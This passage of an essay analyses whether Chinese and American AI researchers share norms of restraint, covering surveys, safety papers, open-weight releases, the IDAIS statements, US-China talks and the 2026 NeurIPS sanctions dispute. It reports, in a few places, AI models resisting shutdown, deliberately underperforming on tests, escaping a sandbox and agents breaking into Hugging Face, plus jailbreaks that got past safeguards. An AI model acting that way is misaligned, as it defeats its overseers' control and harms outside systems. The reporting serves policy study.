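Following individuals, as Sheehan and Zhuang did, partly solves the problem, because people usually keep a LinkedIn page after they stop publishing. Staff lists also help. The Economist traced 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included designers and marketing staff, so the share among researchers may well have been higher. When Meta set up a laboratory for very advanced AI in 2025, seven of the first eleven researchers it named had been born in China, according to a memo that Metz and Tan cite.

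Such lists show who works in a laboratory but not who those people talk to. They also cover only companies that publish or leak them. Contact is therefore hardest to measure in the laboratories where a decision to hold something back would matter most.

### One field or two?

On one reading, Chinese and American AI researchers still form a single field. They attend the same conferences, cite each other and build on each other's models. The WIRED article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reports that Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. It also quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who calls the two countries' AI ecosystems "inextricably enmeshed".

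The data can also be read as showing two fields with a shrinking overlap. The Wire China describes the two economies as "splitting into separate camps", and Gallo and colleagues see two poles, with other countries grouped around them. A growing majority of Chinese researchers train and work in China, and American co-authors have become relatively less important to them.

Both readings can be right because they describe different generations. Chinese researchers who went to the United States before about 2019 mostly stayed there, and they hold many of the influential senior posts. Their younger colleagues are more likely to know American science only from papers. Many people still have ties to both countries, and their number may be growing, but they make up a smaller share of the Chinese field than before.

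The number of people with such ties may matter more for restraint than their share. A few dozen scientists took the argument against missile defence to Moscow, and they had hardly any joint papers. If Chinese and American AI researchers fail to agree on a limit, it will not be because too few of them have met. A falling share could still become a problem later if a growing proportion of the scientists China's leaders trust have never worked abroad.

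### Shared training and shared norms

Researchers who studied in the same laboratories may still disagree about what nobody should build. A doctorate in machine learning teaches them how to design experiments and get papers accepted, which gives them shared tests of validity in Haas's sense, but not necessarily a shared policy aim. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote widely cited papers with prominent American researchers, and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. He now competes with American companies, as many of his American classmates presumably do too. Training at Rice and Stanford did not keep He Jiankui from breaking the norm against heritable genome editing.

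People in the same company can also disagree. The Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic wrote that he left partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with that statement. His employment record shows only a move between two American companies.

To study whether training abroad changes what people believe, researchers could ask Chinese scientists who studied in the United States, and similar colleagues who stayed at home, about specific limits on AI. If the answers differed, it would still be hard to tell whether studying in the United States was the cause, since those who chose to go may have thought differently before they left.

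## Surveys, safety research and release practice: whether AI researchers share norms

A survey would be the simplest way to find out whether Chinese and American AI researchers would hold back the same things, but nobody seems to have asked large samples in both countries the same questions about specific limits. Existing surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so much of the evidence has to come from what laboratories study and release.

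### What the surveys asked

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closest to measuring a norm of restraint. It reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 17 percent of those invited. A strong majority thought machine learning institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, especially logistics.

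Respondents trusted international and scientific organisations a great deal and most Western technology companies moderately, but had little trust in Chinese ones. In an assurance problem, such distrust matters as much as the norm. The survey provides little evidence on whether Chinese researchers trust Western companies, because few authors at leading conferences worked in China at the time.

AI Impacts, a group that asks AI researchers for forecasts, runs much larger surveys. It invited about 20,000 people to the 2023 round, and 2,778 answered, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similar, and that differently worded questions gave similar answers. This addresses concerns about the wording but not about who chose to answer. Thomas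 Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the field is less worried than the respondents.

These headline figures combine all countries. The first round, in 2016, found a large regional difference over timing rather than limits. Respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected this in about 74.

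In China, Zeng and Sun (2023) separately asked the two questions in their paper's title, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. The separation helps because people who think strong AI is impossible have no reason to want a limit on it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* covers students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. They were less keen on pausing AI development than respondents in two American polls from 2023, in which 51 percent and about 60 percent supported a pause. According to a version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI and 6 percent did not. The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction.

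These results suggest less fear of AI in China, but the samples are hard to compare. The American polls sampled the general public rather than students at elite universities, and most of those students will never train a frontier model. Support for state regulation is also a politically safe answer in China, and it doesn't show what respondents think regulators should forbid.

### Safety papers and the money behind them

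Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, counts Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of nearly 15 a month over six months, with a substantial portion written by 11 research groups. Their subjects included making language models "unlearn" things, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. Safety researchers in America and Britain work on the same problems. Technical safety research in China has kept growing since, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*.

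A rising count of Chinese frontier safety papers is only modest evidence that a norm is spreading. The count depends on which papers Concordia classifies as frontier safety, and it tends to rise with Chinese AI research as a whole. Researchers can also publish on safety without giving anything up. A company that learns how to make its model refuse dangerous requests can sell it to more customers.

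A low count wouldn't show indifference either. ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle is a lack of resources, because independent safety work in China has "basically no money". It estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. Chinese law also puts charities under Communist Party leadership and requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved partner. A Chinese graduate who worries about AI therefore has few places to work on it outside the state, companies or an underfunded doctorate.

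The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database. The lab's head, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards. His dual role is close to what Haas means by institutionalisation, but the lab also builds capable models, so Zhou has his own reasons to prefer rules that let that work continue.

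The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025), is China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. It is a network of people already employed at Tsinghua and other institutions, without its own budget and staff. It has no substantial role in testing models, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from both countries. CnAISDA therefore gives foreign scientists someone to talk to, but it could not tell them whether a Chinese company had kept a promise.

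### Do Chinese and Western documents name the same dangers?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official Chinese text on AI risk. TC260 and the national computer emergency response team released version 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In an October study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding but treats it as a useful sign of how China's AI policy community thinks and which standards might follow.

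The warnings about loss of control have become more concrete with each version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in 2024 the drafters said they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added a warning about a sudden leap in intelligence.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites industry reports that models have already disabled scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores. It names no companies, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 break-in by escaped OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If that is the source, Chinese officials are learning about loss of control partly from what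 American companies disclose.

The overlap with Western documents is considerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose contributors come mostly from Western institutions but include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, also covers loss of control, cyberattacks and biological misuse. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that a Chinese think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited the International AI Safety Report in May 2026 to argue that managing these risks had become a global issue. When experts in both countries rely on the same review of the evidence, they have at least begun to share tests of validity.

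Brian Tse, who founded Concordia, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently (interview carried by The Standard). The documents mostly support him, though he might be expected to stress agreement because his organisation promotes exchange between the two sides.

But the differences in ranking are large enough to matter. Framework 3.0 calls innovation and development the first priority. It lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a security risk, whereas many American officials see those controls as a safety measure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the danger of losing control over very advanced AI but gives it medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it is unlikely to happen soon.

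Chinese official usage also gives "safety" a broader meaning. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary AI safety commitments. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that ten of them also had input into national standards that took effect in November 2025. One of the main bodies that drafted the standards helped write sample questions that test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, or that academic research can be a form of extremism. A Chinese company can therefore keep a promise to make its model safe by stopping it from helping with a cyberattack, which Western researchers would recognise as safety, or by stopping it from discussing democracy in Taiwan, which most of them would call censorship.

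### Open and closed releases

Leading Chinese laboratories often publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify it. DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out this way, and Kimi K3 became the largest open-weight model in the world, according to a discussion at Tsinghua CISS. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access to them. Anthropic went further with Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, by withholding it from the general public.

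Companies on each side have departed from the pattern. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, partly in response to Chinese competition, according to bturtel's *Flooding the AI Frontier*. ByteDance publishes only some of its models. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed, but announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open two days after President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* warns that Xi's phrase is an old political slogan about sharing in general, so it may not have been an instruction to publish weights.

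The most interesting exception is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. The company claims the model can automate coding and cybersecurity work almost as well as the best publicly available American models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave it only to trusted partners. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

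The delay is evidence of restraint in the strict sense, since Z.ai could have published the weights immediately. But Z.ai gave up little by waiting. It simultaneously launched a paid service that scans code for weaknesses, and saying that a model is too dangerous to release is good advertising. American companies that hold models back have the same incentive.

### How readily models refuse

Tests of refusals suggest that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. ASPI reports that Britain's AI Security Institute got past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again. In September 2025, US government evaluators compared DeepSeek and American models using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model they tested complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The models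 tested are now old, and the evaluators worked for a rival government, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from bias alone.

But a model that refuses more requests is not always better. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work. A model often can't distinguish an attacker's questions about an attack from a victim's.

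Chinese companies also publish few safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 releases had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more in private, and the count makes them look worse by giving minor updates the same weight as flagship models. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare with the 3.6 percent. More tellingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

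### Duty or recklessness?

Researchers who favour open release often see it as an obligation because it lets outsiders inspect a model, lets defenders adapt it, and prevents a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology. In their view, a laboratory that keeps its weights secret in the name of safety is protecting its revenue. Their opponents reply that publishing weights is irreversible. A company can block a criminal's account or repair a safeguard on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded and modified. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model without a sandbox.

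Framework 3.0 accepts part of each argument. It criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. It also criticises open models, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. I expect many American safety researchers to agree with both criticisms.

 

People within each country also disagree about open release. Technicians at Moonshot told a visiting analyst that their research team favoured it while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, has warned against using AI security as a pretext for restricting open-source models. But Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points to signs that the government may regulate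 them by level of risk, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* discusses what might lead officials to treat future releases as unacceptable. In the United States, the Trump administration has floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and American technology companies large and small have objected, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*.

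Business strategy explains much of the difference between Chinese and American release practices. Releasing models for free wins users and publicity for a little-known Chinese laboratory, while American companies with many paying customers have more to lose by giving their best models away. An employer's release policy may therefore not reflect its researchers' own views on safety, since a researcher at an open Chinese laboratory may privately want more caution and one at a closed American company may care mostly about trade secrets.

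### Where words and conduct diverge

Survey opinion, safety papers and release decisions don't match, partly because they come from different people. Conference authors answer the surveys, laboratories funded by states or companies write most of the safety papers, and executives decide what to release. The strong support in 2021 for reviewing research before publication is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when a competitor is about to launch. The Chinese frameworks mention models that deceive their evaluators, but according to SemiAnalysis they impose no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

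American practice also has a gap, because keeping weights secret limits who can use a model but doesn't stop the company from building it or using it internally. A closed release helps prevent criminals from misusing AI, but it does much less to prevent developers from losing control of it. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test even though nobody had published their weights.

The clearest overlap in conduct is on hacking. Anthropic and Z.ai each limited access to a model because of its hacking capabilities. Two companies' decisions do not establish a norm, and Z.ai may have been copying a successful launch or anticipating what officials wanted. A better test will come when a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because a company that was restricting access only for publicity, or only while its rivals did, would then have little reason to continue.

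## Joint statements and unofficial dialogues on AI

Anthropic and Z.ai each limited access to a model without any agreement between them. Since 2023, a group of senior scientists from China and the West has asked governments to turn such choices into common rules. Its meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), are AI's closest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences. In its statements, the group asks for far more than the Tianjin guidelines contain or Washington and Beijing have accepted.

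Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The British government's AI Safety Summit followed about two weeks later.

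Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, helped to organise that meeting. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, now runs the series with a different local partner each time. In Shanghai the partners included the Shanghai AI Lab, which builds models itself.

### What the five statements ask for

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a set level of capability; independent audits; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
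| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests before and after release; red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate; systems designed to be safe from the start |
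| London, April 2026 | Testing and delayed release for models with dangerous hacking skills; controls on who can use them; safeguards against biological misuse |

The statements have become more precise about releasing models and less demanding about building them. The Oxford text, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called for red lines but did not define any. In Beijing the scientists named specific red lines and wanted governments to forbid developing systems that could cross them. This was the strongest form of restraint, since it would have stopped laboratories from building systems they might soon be able to build.

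The London text calls for governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delay in release, and to set these out in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It does not ask anyone to refrain from building a system. During a delay, trusted defenders would get early access so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement in English and Chinese. It describes such delays as particularly important for open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

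The scientists want developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, though they admit that this would only slow the spread of that knowledge. They also want governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen every order.

The change may be partly because AI systems had already crossed one of the Beijing red lines. The London text reports that some systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. A ban on developing such systems would have come too late. But the signatories do not discuss what became of their earlier proposal, and their silence somewhat weakens the red lines they set.

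The London text is also easier for governments to accept because it targets criminals and terrorists. It would not stop a state from using AI to attack another country's power grid. The 2016 Chinese draft of the biosecurity code also focused mainly on misuse by non-state groups. The Shanghai statement had proposed an international body, but under the London proposal the leading countries would build their own capacity to test models. This would give each government better information about what AI can do, but no way to check on the other.

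The London statement's narrower focus proved a weakness within months. The statement mentions loss of control over AI mainly as a later danger, of which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Participants at the Shanghai meeting had concentrated on AI systems that deceive and resist their developers, so they anticipated that incident better.

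In one respect, the London statement comes closer than its predecessors to Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its signatories predict that within a year, attackers with very few resources will gain some of the hacking abilities that states have. If nothing like this has happened by April 2027, the signatories will have to explain why, and outsiders can see whether they revise their beliefs.

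### Who signed

The published lists of signatories have 19 names for the Oxford statement, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. Four of the Oxford signatories worked in China, as did about half of the Beijing signatories and about a third of the Venice signatories. Most were professors, but the later lists also include policy experts and former officials, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

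Forty-seven people signed at least one of the three statements, and ten of the original 19 signed all three. Yao and Russell have taken part in all five meetings. All four founders signed in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A stable core helps people trust each other, but it also makes the five statements much weaker evidence of agreement than five independent ones would be.

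Only four of the 47 signatories worked for companies that train leading general-purpose models. Three were Chinese: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie, the chief executive and chief scientist of Zhipu (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. The fourth was Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta signed. Another five signatories came from the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI, research institutes that also build models. Chinese laboratories were better represented on these three lists than American ones.

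Z.ai comes closest to showing a link between signing a statement and restraint. In August 2026 it gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners before publishing the weights, roughly as the London statement recommends. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement and its chief scientist the Venice one. But Z.ai also had a commercial reason for the delay. Minutes of the company's discussions might show whether anyone mentioned IDAIS.

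### Broader texts

Other documents involve more people but usually call for less restraint. The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in April 2025 that included researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions, and a second edition followed in 2026. It lists priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Rival laboratories can share some of this work without helping each other build stronger models. That makes the text easy to sign, but it does not commit anyone to give anything up.

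The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence and leaves policy to governments. Bengio chairs it, and Russell, Yao and Zhang are senior advisers, so all four founders of IDAIS helped produce it. A Chinese official who reads the same warning in the report and in an IDAIS statement may therefore be hearing twice from the same people. The report is still useful because it has to cite evidence that others can check.

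The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, returned to the approach of the Beijing statement and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie among the initial supporters, along with Brian Tse of Concordia AI and the heads of several Western groups that campaign on AI risk. A month before that deadline, the American and Chinese governments were still discussing how to warn each other about accidents.

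### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running of these channels is a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began in October 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led it with Fu Ying. The participants, mostly policy specialists and former officials, have focused less on what laboratories build than on military uses of AI, including how far people must keep control of weapons. They have also compiled a glossary, because officials who use the same word for different things can sign a text without agreeing on it.

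The group fits Haas's definition less well than the core of IDAIS does. Its members share an interest in preventing accidental war, but many also want their own side to have the better military AI. They can still be useful, because retired officials know whom to call in a ministry and can tell scientists which proposals an army would never accept. Fu Ying connects the two dialogues, since she also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

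### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

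The Lima statement is the outcome that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue most plausibly influenced. The dialogue had been discussing human control of weapons for five years, but the only evidence of influence is an overlap in people and subjects. Both governments also gave up little by making the statement. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and few leaders would want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Talks between experts may have made it easier for Beijing to state this position publicly, which it had not done jointly with Washington before.

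Little happened for the next year and a half. In May 2026, President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The scientists in London had asked the two countries to work together on this a month earlier.

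The resemblance is suggestive, but the London statement is not the only possible source. After Mythos, American officials were already aware of the danger. Tsinghua posted the statement on 27 May, after the summit, so any influence on the summit probably came through private briefings. An official paper that cited the scientists would be better evidence of influence than a shared phrase.

In September, American and Chinese officials held the first session of the new dialogue during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The leaders then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue",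 according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry called them the China-US AI Dialogue.

Bessent described the plans for November in a speech in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The London statement had called for such testing to be compulsory and to lead to delays, whereas governments can exchange best practices without requiring anything of developers.

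### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He added that SI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes well beyond the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

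VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that that account names no limits on military systems. Bessent may have reported a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to write down, or he may have made a general remark sound like a promise. Until the Chinese government confirms his version, it is weak evidence of what China has accepted.

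It is less certain that the separate dialogue between officials took place. When Gilad Abiri's article appeared in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, on 24 November, a caption still described the next session as set for that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th, but a single report of a plan does not establish that they met. The session was supposed to settle practical matters, such as who would answer the incident channel, and was distinct from the presidents' conversation on the 19th.

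### What the governments refused

Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, though he also said that it needed watching. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips that same week, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies might rent computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by United Daily News.

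China has not offered a slowdown either. Its foreign ministry said in September that it wanted to keep talking to Washington, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This lets Beijing welcome the dialogue without accepting many rules there or letting the two countries write the rules for everyone. Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that a freeze would preserve the American lead.

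In terms of the arms race model described earlier, Bessent's remarks suggest that the American government prefers racing alone to joint restraint. If he meant what he said, better assurances from Chinese scientists would not change American policy, but evidence that the leader in the race could lose control of its own systems might. Views in Washington differ, however. After the summit, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in the development of advanced AI.

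Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, gives a different reason for the talks. In the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he says Trump feels freer to approve them because he is confident the United States is ahead. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right about Trump's motive, the talks could end once China catches up, whatever the scientists on either side believe.

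### How far does the comparison with Pugwash hold?

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as a successor to Pugwash. The comparison fits some features better than others. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so the favorable comparison partly reflects that connection.

Secrecy made conversations at Pugwash valuable, whereas AI scientists can read most of each other's work online. They can't read about how the newest models behave inside the companies that build them, but professors at an IDAIS meeting usually don't know this either. Unlike the insiders who attended Pugwash, most IDAIS participants have no secrets they are forbidden to share.

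The scientists seem to have good **access to leaders** in China. They met senior officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and the organisers report that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. Xi wrote Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. Bengio and Russell have testified before the US Senate, but none of the five meetings has taken place in the United States, where authority is more dispersed and the present administration is openly hostile to regulation. Soviet scientists faced a similar imbalance in the 1980s, when Gorbachev was willing to stop nuclear testing and Reagan was not.

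Pugwash had no real equivalent to companies' control of AI. When Brezhnev gave up most of his missile defences, the engineers had to stop because they worked for him. An American president who accepted the London statement would still need a law or the companies' consent to carry it out. Scientists can also go directly to the companies, which is quicker. But of the four people from Z.ai, ByteDance and Anthropic who signed in Beijing or Venice, only Zhang Peng ran his company.

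The comparison is weakest on verification. Satellites could check the limits on missile defence, but they cannot show what a model has learned or who is using it. The Venice statement called for research on this problem. The US and Chinese governments have done less. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how their understanding on military AI would work in practice.

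Even a willing inspector would find human control hard to check. Suppose an officer approves 100 machine-suggested targets an hour. A human is involved in every decision, but has only 36 seconds for each on average. One government could call this human control and the other a formality, and Bessent's account would not resolve the disagreement.

The incident channel has a similar problem. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could convince its rival that AI agents found inside the rival's power grid or other sensitive systems were not part of a deliberate attack. A phone call would help prevent immediate retaliation, but an attacker would also say the intrusion was an accident. The receiving government would need evidence, such as logs from the company that built the agents, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand to provide it.

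### Whom do the signatories speak for?

Critics can fairly object that a few famous scientists speak only for themselves. No one elected them, and the organisers choose whom to invite. The first three statements had 47 signatories, fewer than one for every 500 authors at NeurIPS in 2025. Many are also near the end of their careers, so they would lose less from a limit on AI development than a student in Shenzhen or an engineer with shares in OpenAI would. Some of the Chinese signatories hold official posts and may have needed permission to sign.

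Defenders of the AI dialogues can reply that Pugwash didn't represent physicists either. The scientists who argued against missile defence in Moscow were a handful of senior men whom the leadership trusted, and most Soviet engineers would probably have disagreed with them. Persuading a government takes people who can get a meeting and explain the problem well, and Bengio and Yao can do both.

This seems to me a good reply if the statements are meant to influence governments, but a poor one if they are meant to show that AI researchers share a norm. To show that, people in the laboratories have to be willing to sign, and preferably to refuse work that breaks the norm. Employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Their signatures should count for more than professors' because they have jobs and equity to lose. But the letter would be evidence of a norm common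 to both countries only if people at Chinese companies had signed it too, and they would have had to consider how their government as well as their employer might react.

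## A dispute that tested the community: the NeurIPS sanctions rule of 2026

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, researchers in other countries refused to review papers, and the organisers apologised and narrowed the rule four days after publishing it. The dispute tested researchers' commitment to their community in a way that joint statements can't, because a researcher who stays away from NeurIPS can miss out on a publication or a job offer.

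### Why researchers need NeurIPS

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the hardest to get into. In 2025 it received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, about one in four (NeurIPS, 2025). An accepted paper helps a student find a first job and a professor win a promotion or grant. It also counts in China because the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, gives NeurIPS the top grade in its list of recommended conferences.

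Companies go to NeurIPS to recruit the industry's best talent, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026), which notes that the Chinese technology company Huawei used to sponsor the conference. Chinese companies compete just as hard at its sister conference, ICML, where they courted researchers at exhibition stands and on a cruise in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击*. NeurIPS also gives American companies a chance to meet researchers who trained in China.

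The conference depends on Chinese researchers too. The Wire China cites an analysis showing that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor of papers in 2025. The conference also relies on volunteers to do most of the work of choosing papers. In 2025 it had 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, who oversee the reviews.

### From the handbook to the apology

Press accounts differ by a day on some of these events, but the statements themselves settle most of the dates.

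- **23 March.** The NeurIPS Foundation, a Californian non-profit, published its handbook for the 2026 conference. It said that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It linked to a US government search tool to show which institutions it meant.
- **25 March.** The CCF called on Chinese computer scientists to refuse to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list if the organisers did not promptly correct the rule.
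- **26 March.** The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal and said that it would delete NeurIPS from its own list. A third body, the China Society of Image and Graphics, also objected. CAST, the party-led federation to which such societies belong, condemned the rule.
- **27 March.** CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026, and said that papers accepted there would not count as representative work in applications for its projects. The organisers apologised later that day.

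CAST denounced NeurIPS on the 26th and cut funding on the 27th, but several accounts treat the two steps as one. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes the denunciation as accusing the conference of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* dates the funding cut to the 26th, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) is dated the 27th and took effect that day. Yicai Global (2026) had reported it by 11:06 that morning. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, confirms that the apology came soon after the funding cut.

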